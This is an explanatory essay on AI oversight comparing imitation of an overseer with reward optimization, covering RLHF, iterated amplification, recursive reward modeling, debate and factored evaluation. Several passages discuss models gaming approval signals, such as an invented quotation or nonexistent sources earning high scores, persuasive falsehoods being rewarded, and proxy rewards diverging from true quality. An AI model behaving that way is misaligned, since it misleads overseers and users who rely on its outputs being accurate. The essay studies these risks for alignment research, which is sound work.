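# From imitating an overseer to being rewarded by one: what changes in AI oversight

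## What is the difference between copying an overseer and being scored by one?

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of writing until it can continue almost any passage. At this stage, it only predicts text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of such a model responding to a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Turning the model into a useful assistant takes a second round of training, which needs information about which outputs are good.

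The overseer is whoever or whatever supplies that information. It can be a person, a team, another trained model, a program that checks answers, or a person assisted by models. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For each input $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible output $y$, where $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the model. Training changes $\theta$, which shifts probability from some outputs to others.

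When success can be measured exactly, the overseer can be very simple. For an arithmetic problem, a few lines of code can compare the answer with the known result. Such a program can't be swayed by flattery, as Verma (2026) points out in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, but it may still check the wrong thing. Most of what people want from an assistant can't be measured exactly. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and got two competent poems. A reader may well prefer one of them, but nobody can write a formula for that preference, so developers have to rely on someone's judgment.

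### Learning from demonstrations

One way for an overseer to lend its judgment is to do the task itself. In imitation, developers collect demonstrations, which are inputs paired with outputs that the overseer produced, and adjust the policy to make those outputs more probable. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

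where $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $y_i$ is the output that the overseer produced for the input $x_i$. A demonstration to which the policy gives probability 0.2 contributes a loss of about 1.6. Once the probability has risen to 0.9, the contribution is about 0.1.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The log-probability of a whole output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so training a model to imitate a demonstration corrects it slightly at every token. Developers call this training supervised fine-tuning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relates it to behavior cloning, an older method by which machines learn from an expert's recorded actions.

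The imitation loss is lowest when the policy gives each answer as often as the overseer would. If the overseer would answer a question one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time, a policy that minimizes the loss does the same.

### Learning from scores

An overseer can also leave the work to the policy and judge the result. In reward optimization, the policy draws an output $y$ from its own distribution, the overseer returns a score $r(x,y)$, and training adjusts the policy so that the average score rises:

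$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, taken over inputs $x$ from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ and over the outputs that the policy draws for them.

There is an obstacle. Training a neural network means working out how a small change in $\theta$ would change the result, and nobody can differentiate a person's opinion of a poem. The way around it is an identity from calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. For a fixed input,

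$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The last expression is an average over the policy's own outputs, so we can estimate it from samples. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, draws an output, gets its score, and moves $\theta$ in the direction that makes that output more probable, by an amount proportional to the score. The method needs only the overseer's scores, so the overseer can be a black box.

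Developers usually subtract a baseline from the score, such as the average score of several outputs to the same input. The update then makes outputs that score above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline makes the update less noisy without changing its expected direction, as long as the baseline does not depend on the output. Algorithms now commonly used, such as PPO and GRPO, build on the same update and limit how far the policy can move in one step.

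### One question, three answers

Suppose a user asks for a one-sentence summary of a news story and only three outputs are possible. Answer A is accurate and short, B is accurate but rambling, and C is fluent but gets a fact wrong. The policy currently produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. An overseer asked to write a summary writes A, while one asked to score the three gives A a 1, B a 0.6 and C a 0.

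Suppose each answer has one adjustable number, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Imitation pushes the demonstrated answer's number up by one minus its probability, and every other answer's number down by its probability. Reward optimization pushes each answer's number, on average, by the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the mean score (0.5 here).

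| Answer | Policy's probability | Push from imitation | Overseer's score | Average push from reward optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate, short | 0.20 | +0.80 | 1.0 | +0.10 |
| B: accurate, rambling | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.6 | +0.05 |
| C: fluent, wrong | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.0 | −0.15 |

Imitation makes the output in row B less likely because the overseer did not write it. Reward optimization makes it more likely because the policy produces it half the time and the overseer scores it above the current average. In imitation the overseer chooses the output that training reinforces, while in reward optimization the policy generates the outputs and the overseer only decides how much each one counts. Jiang and colleagues make the same distinction between training on pairs that an expert annotated and training on the model's own generations.

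If the policy gave A a probability of one in a million, imitation would push that probability up harder than before, while reward optimization would barely change it, because the policy would hardly ever produce A for the overseer to score. By writing answers, an overseer can therefore introduce one that the policy would not have found. Scoring the policy's own answers can instead reinforce one that no overseer would have written.

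Imitation stops changing the policy once its probabilities match the overseer's frequencies, while reward optimization, if left to run, continues until the top-scoring answer has all the probability. B's gain in the table is temporary because the mean score rises past 0.6 as C becomes less likely, and B then starts to lose probability to A. Both methods end at A in this example only because the overseer gives the highest score to the answer the overseer would have written.

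Some researchers think the distinction is smaller than this. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrite the imitation update as a REINFORCE update in which the reward is 1 if the sampled output equals the demonstration and 0 otherwise, weighted by one divided by the output's probability. In the table, the policy draws A one time in five and the weight is five, so the two cancel and the push is still +0.80. Jiang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training reduce to a single objective. The algebra is right, but only the overseer's own output can earn this reward, which is why *GFT* (2026) describes imitation as a degenerate case of reinforcement learning. The practical difference remains, because the policy gets no reward for a different output it comes up with itself.

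### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning consumes far more outputs than people can read, so developers usually train a stand-in for the human overseer. They show people two outputs for the same input and ask which is better. Then they fit a reward model, a model that predicts the judgment, with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

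The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the collected pairs, where $y_c$ is the output the judge chose and $y_r$ is the one the judge rejected. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number.

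The formula assumes that each output has one underlying strength and that people's choices are noisy measurements of it. Occasional mistakes tend to average out over many comparisons, but the judges' consistent preferences, such as favoring longer answers, become part of the score.

### The usual pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, combines these pieces in a fixed order. The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, built in 2022. According to Lambert, its developers first fine-tuned a language model on roughly 10,000 demonstrations, mostly written by people. They then trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and finally ran reinforcement learning against that reward model on 31,000 prompts.

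Verma's practical case for starting with imitation is that an overseer can't distinguish between a policy's outputs if the policy can't yet produce a well-formed attempt. As in the three-answer example, the push on each answer depends on how far its score lies from the mean, so the pushes are all zero if every output scores zero.

Later recipes are larger and have more stages. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million demonstrations for imitation and about a million preference pairs. It then added reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. Most of the demonstrations came from other language models, so the overseer in the imitation stage was largely a machine.

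### How far the policy has moved

Developers rarely let the score be the only thing that counts. The starting policy already writes fluent, sensible text, and they want to keep that, so they subtract a penalty for drifting away from it. The usual gauge of drift is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the average log-ratio between the new and the old probability of the outputs that the new policy produces:

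$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows quickly when the new policy favors outputs that the old one found improbable. The full objective, which *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives in its current form, is the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert derives the policy that solves it exactly:

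$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy is therefore the starting policy with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. For the three summaries, $\beta = 0.5$ moves the probabilities from 20, 50 and 30% to about 43, 48 and 9%, with a KL divergence of 0.20. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises answer A's probability to 96% and the divergence to 1.39. A weaker penalty gives the overseer's scores more influence, including any errors in them.

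The two methods also differ in the order of the arguments to the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. Lambert shows that minimizing the imitation loss amounts to minimizing the divergence from the overseer's distribution to the policy's, averaged over the overseer's outputs. Reward optimization with a KL penalty minimizes the divergence from the policy's distribution to the reweighted distribution above, averaged over the policy's outputs.

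Scores can also steer a model's outputs without changing $\theta$. In best-of-$n$, the policy generates $n$ outputs and the user receives the one with the highest score. With four draws from the original policy, the user would receive answer A about 59% of the time, B 40% and C less than 1%. The divergence of this distribution from the original policy is 0.52. Best-of-$n$ is still reward optimization, because the score determines which of the policy's outputs the user receives.

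### The score and the thing it stands for

The proxy reward is the score that training or selection pushes up, and the true reward is the quality people want. In RLHF, the two can differ for at least two reasons: the judges can misjudge an output, and the reward model can mispredict the judges. Lambert considers a reward model at best correlated with how well the finished system serves its users. Replacing the reward model with a program removes the second source of error, but the program's score may still differ from the true reward. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

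The gap is hard to study because usually nobody can measure the true reward directly. A common workaround, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits to Gao and colleagues, replaces the human judges with a large "gold" reward model. The gold score isn't used in training, and researchers can track it alongside the proxy without paying people to read every output. According to Goodhart's law, they should expect the proxy to stop being a good measure once it becomes the target.

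An overseer has the same flaws whether a policy copies it or is scored by it, but those flaws can have different effects. For example, a reviewer who never checks citations may still never invent a source, so a policy that copies the reviewer's reports would have no invented sources to copy. As a judge, though, the same reviewer gives full marks to a report whose sources do not exist. The choice between copying and scoring also applies to more elaborate overseers, such as an amplified overseer, which consults copies of the current model to answer or judge better than it could alone.

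## How do amplification and related schemes work in each version?

Copying and scoring both require an overseer with enough skill at the task. Most people can summarize a news story or grade someone else's summary, but almost nobody can draft sound economic policy for a country, and judging a draft may require waiting several years to see what happens to growth. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call such tasks "beyond human scale". Their proposal, iterated amplification, lets a person consult copies of the model being trained, then trains the model on what the person and the copies achieve together.

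### One round of amplification

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of working out how many pineapples there are in Denmark. A person who has no idea can split this into smaller questions about how many people live in Denmark, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long a pineapple stays in storage. A separate copy of the current model answers each one. If the answers are six million, half a pineapple and two weeks, the person can calculate that Denmark holds about 115,000 pineapples at any time.

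The person and the copies together form the amplified overseer. The next step, distillation, trains a new model to answer the original question directly, without the subquestions. In the following round, the person consults copies of the new model. They can now handle pineapple-sized questions on their own, so the person can take on something harder. If $X$ is the model and $H$ the person, each round replaces $X$ as follows:

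$$X \leftarrow \mathrm{Distill}\big(\mathrm{Amplify}^{H}(X)\big).$$

At first $X$ answers at random, so $H$ ignores it and answers only the questions that one person can manage alone. As $X$ learns those answers, $H$ begins to rely on it for easy pieces and can answer a wider range of questions. A reader of Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) calculated that if the person consults two copies of the model each time and the first model contributes nothing, then after $n$ rounds the model would imitate a group of $2^n - 1$ people, or 1,023 people after ten rounds. This calculation assumes that every distillation is perfect.

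Cotra compares the process to AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself to play Go. Its neural network suggests moves, a search procedure runs the network many times to find better ones, and the network is then trained to predict the moves the search selected. The search corresponds to amplification. The rules of Go determine who won, but Christiano and colleagues point out that iterated amplification has no such external objective, and that the only standard for a good answer comes from how the person splits the question and combines the results.

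Their implementation runs four processes at once:

1. $H$ answers sampled questions with help from $X$, and the system records every subquestion and final answer that $H$ writes.
2. A second model, $H'$, learns to predict those decisions.
3. $H'$ takes over from $H$ and, again with help from $X$, produces many more pairs of questions and answers.
4. $X$ learns from these pairs by supervised learning.

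The stand-in saves human effort because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. On five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points, $X$ learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. But in these experiments a program took the person's place, and it already contained a good way to split each puzzle. The results are evidence that the loop can run stably, but they don't show whether people can split up real problems.

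### Two ways to distill

The amplified overseer can answer a question $Q$, or it can judge an answer that the model gives. In the first version of distillation, the overseer produces an answer $A^*$ and the model learns to imitate it:

$$A^* = \mathrm{Amplify}^{H}(X)(Q).$$

In the second version, the model proposes an answer $A$ and the overseer's judgment of it becomes the reward:

$$r(Q,A) = \mathrm{Amplify}^{H}(X)(\text{“How good is } A \text{ as an answer to } Q\text{?”}).$$

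In the pineapple example, the first version trains the model to answer 115,000. In the second version, the model might answer 100,000 on one attempt and five million on another, and the person uses the copies' help to give 100,000 a high score and five million a low one.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls the first version imitative amplification and the second approval-based amplification. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the amplified overseer and training the model to maximize it, for reasons given in the next section. *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018) presents the scheme as an outline with interchangeable parts. Two systems called iterated amplification can therefore differ in whether the model is trained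 to copy the overseer or to score well with it.

### Splitting the task or splitting the judgment

Both versions depend on factored cognition, the idea that people can break hard thinking into pieces small enough for someone to do or check without seeing the whole. The research non-profit Ought tested this idea with human participants in place of models. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), its early experiments used factored generation, in which participants split a task, delegated the pieces and used the results to complete it. In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, which splits up the work of judging what an expert has produced. A model could be trained to imitate the answers from factored generation or be rewarded using the judgments from factored evaluation.

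Ought (2020) tried factored evaluation on claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review, made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge saw only one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to hold. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

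The procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and one of 25 false claims. Judges who saw a bare claim with no argument did no better than chance, so the arguments evidently helped. But the result depends heavily on the passing thresholds, which Ought chose after seeing the data. Accuracy was 69% with the best thresholds and 55% with another plausible choice. Under a third setting, the procedure accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. Human experts wrote all the arguments, so the experiment did not test what happens when a model trains against the judges.

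Leike and colleagues have their own names for both uses of splitting. In what they call imitating expert reasoning, a model learns to ask subquestions and combine the answers as an expert would, including steps the expert would normally leave unspoken. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a related method, in which a model calls copies of itself to work through a very long input. Its developers recorded a large model working this way, filtered the records, and trained a much smaller model on what remained. The small model learned to carry out the process, whereas distillation in iterated amplification trains a model only on the question and the final answer.

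Leike and colleagues favor recursive reward modeling. A user first trains a model on a task that people can judge unaided. That model helps the user judge a second model on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. Suppose the user wants a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every judgment would take far too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. The user grades the novel with the help of their reports, and a reward model trained on those grades supplies the reward. The user trains the assistants in the same way, by grading their reports.

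In the discussion below Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), Leike stressed that this scheme divides only the evaluation of a task. Nobody has to know how to split up the writing of a novel, for example. Dividing only the evaluation is attractive if judging a result is easier than producing it, which Leike and colleagues assume for many tasks. But the division has to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the novel plagiarizes another book, nothing in the score discourages plagiarism, and Leike and colleagues warn that training may push a neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. They also leave open whether the assistants' mistakes grow from one stage to the next.

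Leike gave a small example in that discussion. One model proposes a plan $x$, a second names the plan's greatest weakness $y$, and the user decides whether the plan survives the criticism, written $\varphi(x,y)$. The first model succeeds if there is a plan that survives every criticism:

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x,y).$$

This is close to debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two copies of a model take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The model trains by playing against itself and is rewarded for winning. The judge never writes an answer, so the model has nothing to copy, and debate in this form is always reward optimization. Debate relies on the truth being easier to defend than a lie. Christiano, in the same discussion, did not count debate as strictly an instance of iterated amplification, but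 thought that either both would work or neither would.

| Scheme | What the helpers contribute | What the new model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | Answers to subquestions | The amplified overseer's answer |
| Imitating expert reasoning | Answers to subquestions | The expert's steps in splitting and combining |
| Approval-based amplification | Help with judging an answer | The amplified overseer's score |
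| Recursive reward modeling | Reports on aspects of a result | A reward model fitted to the assisted user's judgments |
| Factored evaluation | Verdicts on single steps | The combined verdict, if used as a reward |
| Debate | Arguments from two opposing copies | The judge's choice of winner |

### Do both versions end at the same answer?

Saunders (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, argued that the two versions of amplification are nearly equivalent given unlimited computation. Let $M_1$ be the current model, $M_2$ the amplified overseer built from copies of $M_1$, $Y$ a question, $D$ the set of possible answers, and $s(X)$ the overseer's reply to "How good is answer $X$ to $Y$?"

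The imitation update, as Saunders defines it, has three steps:

1. Take an answer from $M_1$ and call it $X^*$.
2. Draw another answer $X$ from $D$. If $s(X) > s(X^*)$, let $X$ replace $X^*$. Repeat this as many times as the budget allows.
3. Adjust the model along $\nabla_\theta\, p_M(X^*)$, the direction that makes $X^*$ more probable.

For an answer $X$ drawn from $M_1$, the reinforcement learning update is the REINFORCE step

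$$s(X)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_M(X).$$

With a perfect distillation algorithm and no limit on computation, Saunders claims, both updates converge on the answer of which the overseer approves most:

$$\arg\max_{X\in D}\, s(X).$$

In practice, the imitation update and REINFORCE would differ in speed. Saunders expects imitation to be faster when human data provides a good starting point, since the model then needs to explore less, and REINFORCE to be faster when the starting point is poor or the demonstration is hard to reproduce exactly.

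A single system could also use imitation for some questions and reward for others. In one of Saunders's examples, the model learns which move to make in a video game by maximizing the overseer's answer to "how good is this move?" It learns to answer that question by imitating an amplified reasoner, which asks for the most useful information about the move's consequences. A third round of training can then reward the model for supplying useful information.

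Wei Dai, commenting on the post, did not see why an imitator should look for the highest-scoring answer. If the amplified overseer considers only a few possibilities, perhaps for safety, a faithful imitator should give the overseer's answer, even if the overseer would have scored another answer higher. Rohin Shah objected that both of Saunders's updates are reinforcement learning. If any other reward function replaced the overseer's score, the supposed imitation update would be a familiar kind of random search combined with gradient steps. Shah suggested that actual imitation would involve having the amplified overseer answer many questions and training the model on the resulting question-answer pairs.

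The algebra supports Shah. Saunders's third step raises the probability of $X^*$, just as ordinary imitation raises the probability of a demonstration, but the search has already chosen $X^*$ by its score. The usual imitation loss, which takes a logarithm, would change the size of the step but not which answer it makes more likely.

In the previous section's example, the overseer scores the short, accurate news summary A above the rambling B and the false C. Suppose the overseer would write B if asked for a summary. Shah's form of imitation then ends at B, while both of Saunders's updates end at A, so searching for a high score produces a better summary. Suppose there is also a fourth summary, D, whose invented quotation impresses the overseer so much that it scores D above A. Both of Saunders's updates then end at D, while Shah's imitation still ends at B.

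Saunders replied that the person the model imitates may do anything, including search all possible outputs for the one with the best score. Imitation then reproduces the result. Designers could tell people to search only a little, but Saunders thought this might be hard without making the system less capable, and nobody had yet worked out what a safe limited search would look like. Wei Dai also worried that long training would eventually find answers that exploit flaws in the overseer, and Saunders agreed that this could happen in both versions.

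Shah and Wei Dai are right about the updates as written, and Saunders is right that an imitation loss does not rule out search. A system moves from imitation to reward optimization when some part of it generates many outputs and selects among them by the overseer's score. This search can happen in the training algorithm, in a best-of-$n$ step that produces the demonstrations, or in the work of the person the model copies.

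AlphaGo Zero's network learns to predict moves, which looks like imitation, but the moves come from a search that selects for winning. Filtering demonstrations by quality before training on them is a weaker form of the same selection. Its strength depends on how many attempts the filter discards and what criteria it uses.

The opposite confusion is also possible, because developers can use reinforcement learning to imitate an expert. Cotra mentions training a model to fool a second model that tries to tell the first model's actions from the expert's. The first model earns a reward for resembling the expert, so its best policy is still to behave as the expert does. Christiano, replying to Shah, wrote that "imitation learning" usually brought to mind methods of this kind. Classifying a scheme by what its score measures is therefore safer than classifying it by the name of its algorithm.

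### One answer, one score

Shah also asked why approval-based amplification would need reinforcement learning. Much of that field deals with long sequences of actions, in which it is hard to tell which early action led to a later reward. Here the overseer scores an answer as soon as it is complete. Christiano agreed that one could instead call the problem a contextual bandit, in which each round consists of seeing a situation, taking one action and receiving a reward. In amplification the situation is the question, the action is a complete answer and the reward is the overseer's score. The training algorithm still resembles REINFORCE with a baseline, because the model writes its answer one word at a time and only the finished answer gets a score.

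Each round ends with the score, so the model is not rewarded for anything its answer causes later. Hubinger calls such a reward myopic. Leike and colleagues think that myopic training may avoid some failures, since a harmful plan may need several steps to succeed. The drawback is that the overseer has to foresee an answer's long-term consequences and include them in the score. Myopia also does not protect the overseer from the answer being scored, since a persuasive falsehood can be rewarded in a single step. Christiano added that if the overseer judges by conversing with an assistant, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

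### What each version would produce if training were perfect

Hubinger compares the two versions on outer alignment, that is, whether we would like a model that was truly trying to optimize its training objective. Outer alignment doesn't cover whether training would produce such a model.

For imitative amplification, perfect training ends at a model that answers exactly as a person would with access to that same model:

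$$M = \mathrm{Amp}(M),$$

where $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ is Hubinger's notation for a person answering questions with help from $M$. Christiano named this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". One can picture it as an enormous tree of people, each of whom can put questions to the people below. Reaching it exactly would take unlimited data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

Whether imitative amplification is outer aligned therefore depends on whether this tree of people would give answers we want. Hubinger is hopeful because the tree contains only people, whom designers can choose and instruct. The people could still follow a bad policy, by accident or on purpose. Saunders's reply to Shah also applies here. If people in the tree search for the highest-scoring answers, the tree contains the kind of optimization that imitation was meant to leave out.

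Approval-based amplification generally has a different limit, a tree in which people alternate with models. Each model maximizes the approval of a person who consults an earlier model trained the same way, so every judgment relies on advice from a model selected for winning approval. Predicting what this tree would do means predicting which answers win the most approval. Hubinger considers it quite difficult to guarantee that those answers would be good, since the models might game the approval signal.

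The same feature could make the approval-based tree more capable. If people recognize good ideas more easily than they produce them, a model that seeks approval could offer arguments that nobody in an all-human tree would have thought of. It could also offer convincing but worthless ideas, and if these took years to fail, the method would look better than it was until then.

Hubinger notes that one way to get from approval back to HCH is for the person to decide on an answer before seeing the model's, and then score the model's answer by how close it comes. The highest score then goes to the answer the person would have given anyway, so a better answer doesn't score any higher.

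## Why not stay with imitation?

Ordinary imitation also gives a model no credit for answering better than its overseer. Researchers cite this as one reason for moving to rewards. The other reasons they cite are that some models cannot match their overseer, that cautious developers need to keep up with less cautious ones, and that imitation itself causes errors.

### What people can judge but not demonstrate

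Verma ran into the limit of imitation while training a model to use a search engine. In the demonstrations, people searched, read the results, judged them inadequate, and searched again with a better query before answering. The trained model wrote well-formed queries and confident answers, but on a real question it searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It had not learned when a second search was worth making, even though hundreds of demonstrations included one.

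Verma concludes that imitation can teach a model anything people can demonstrate, but not tasks where they can only judge the result. More demonstrations don't solve this, because whether the model should search again depends on the question, the results so far and what it already knows, and no dataset covers every combination. Even a model that imitated perfectly would be only as good as the demonstrator. Rewarding correct final answers lets the model discover a better search query that nobody demonstrated, although Verma found that reinforcement learning mostly made the model more reliable at things it could already do.

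The ceiling is a serious problem for a model that copies an unaided person, but less clearly so for amplification, where the demonstrator consults the latest model and so improves each round. Christiano has made a similar point about robots. A person who is bad at steering a robot arm can get help from an AI that handles the basic motions, and a second AI can learn from what the two do together. The ceiling counts against imitative amplification only if even an amplified overseer will recognize good answers that it couldn't have produced. Saunders suspects that this is true for many problems, and would use imitation as far as possible and approval only where imitation fails.

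### When the model cannot match the overseer

Amplification also makes the overseer harder to imitate. After enough rounds, the overseer's answers may depend on more thinking than the model can do by itself. The model can then only approximate those answers, and Christiano argues that the closest approximation may be a bad answer.

*Against mimicry*, an undated Arbital essay by Christiano, describes a robot that learns to stack blocks by copying a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds. In the other 5% of trials, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can reproduce the person's failures almost exactly, so by many natural measures of similarity, it imitates the person best by failing every time.

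The imitation loss favors the same result. One demonstration in twenty contains a collapse, so the robot can lower the loss by making a collapse more probable. It can't reproduce the other nineteen, and making a slow, successful stack more probable doesn't lower the loss because no demonstration contains one. Training therefore pushes the robot toward failure, although the person would much rather have the slow stack.

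Something similar could happen with a language model. Suppose an amplified overseer usually answers a hard question with a short derivation that the model can't produce, and occasionally writes that it couldn't work out the answer. The model might be able to find a longer derivation, but it gets a lower imitation loss by admitting failure.

Christiano finds a copycat attractive because it never does anything its user wouldn't do. A system that can't match its user exactly doesn't provide that assurance. In the block example nobody would even want the assurance, because it would rule out stacking slowly, which the person never does. Christiano's fallback is to maximize a score, such as a rater's judgment of how well the robot reproduced the intended behavior. He still recommends looking for ways to repair direct imitation, because maximization has its own problems.

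Wei Dai suggested that the overseer could instead simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child. It could make the material gradually harder, back off when the model stops learning, and then try a different way to improve that the model might be able to follow. In the block example, the person would demonstrate slow stacking, which would solve the problem. Wei Dai got no reply to this suggestion. The approach works well if the overseer knows what the model can do. If not, the overseer has to judge the model's outputs after all, to find out which lessons improve them. It would still only be choosing among a few lessons rather than rewarding every answer.

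### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

Christiano also worries about competitiveness. If reinforcement learning produces much more capable systems, developers are unlikely to adopt a safety method that excludes it. Wei Dai asked what reinforcement learning would add to amplification. Developers usually use it because they have no demonstrator, judging takes less effort than demonstrating, or they want to outperform the demonstrator. None of these reasons seemed to apply when an amplified overseer could already give demonstrations at the level the trained model was supposed to reach.

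Christiano could not see how a system limited to supervised learning would be competitive, unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing, in which case nobody would need to worry about its dangers. An overseer that needed ten times as much compute as the model would have to score fewer than one in ten of the model's outputs, but Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown might be small compared with the loss from giving up reinforcement learning.

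That reply assumes an advantage without saying where it comes from, but another part of the same discussion offers a possible source. Some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. An overseer that approves only of actions it understands would never reward them, and presumably would never demonstrate them either. Wei Dai asked why the overseer couldn't look at the evidence that an action had worked. Christiano answered that a model gains many abilities from training on a lot of data, and that it is far from obvious how an overseer following an explicit procedure could extract from the same data everything the model had learned. If so, imitation is at a disadvantage wherever skill comes from experience that nobody can put into words. But Christiano acknowledged that an overseer is also easier to mislead if it approves of actions because similar ones worked before.

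Hubinger was more optimistic that imitation could stay competitive. Imitative amplification is a language-modeling problem, so general progress in language models should carry over to it. Developers could also concentrate training on the most important questions without changing what a perfect imitator would do. Hubinger doubted that the method would produce fine motor control, but thought the first very capable systems might be most useful for tasks such as designing their successors, for which language could be enough.

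### Why Ought switched to judging

Ought switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the judging of answers ("factored evaluation") mostly for practical reasons. (It first used "factored cognition" only for splitting up tasks, and later for both.) Ought found that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree of subtasks. One shortcut was to have an expert answer for a whole branch, and let an adversary choose which branches to expand, hoping to find one where the splitting failed. An experiment with this shortcut was already close to factored evaluation.

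Ought also saw little point in rebuilding an expert's answer out of small steps if the expert could give it directly and other people could check it. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a hard Sudoku. The remaining reason is that imitation relies on demonstrations, which show the intended behavior but don't rank the ways of falling short of it. A model that can't reproduce the behavior exactly therefore also needs some measure of how far each attempt is from it. Factored evaluation provides a ranking by determining which of two answers is better. Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter connects this reason to *Against mimicry*.

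Judging turned out to need large trees too. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict on the original question. In October 2019 Ought said it had not yet shown factored evaluation to work reliably. In Ought's later experiment on film reviews, participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even in arguments of one to five steps.

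All of these judges were people, so the switch is weak evidence about how models learn best. Ought did try imitation on a small scale, by training GPT-2, an early language model, to break estimation questions into steps. One such question was how many cells an adult frog has. The model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. Ought expected deployed systems would probably use both generation and evaluation.

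### How small errors compound

Imitation can also produce errors that the overseer never makes. In a long task, each action affects the situation the system faces next, but the demonstrations cover only situations that the overseer reached. For example, a car that learns from recordings of a careful driver gets few examples of steering back from the edge of the road. One mistake can put the car in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another.

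In 2010 Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the policy $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^\star$ at a rate of $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations the expert encounters, and each of $H$ steps is worth up to one point. If $J$ is a policy's expected total, then, up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \varepsilon H^2.$$

Suppose a task has 100 steps, each worth one point, and the chance of a slip is 0.001 at each step. A policy that recovers from every slip at the cost of one point loses 0.1 points on average. A policy that never recovers, and earns nothing from its first slip onward, loses about 4.9. If the task is twice as long, the first policy loses 0.2 points and the second loses 18.8, almost four times as much.

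One remedy is to let the policy act, then ask the expert what to do in each situation the policy reaches. Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, a method of this kind, in 2011, and on-policy distillation applies a similar idea to language models. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with little added loss, the policy's total loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary imitation can do as well without asking the expert anything further. Their analysis uses the standard logarithmic imitation loss. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

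$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

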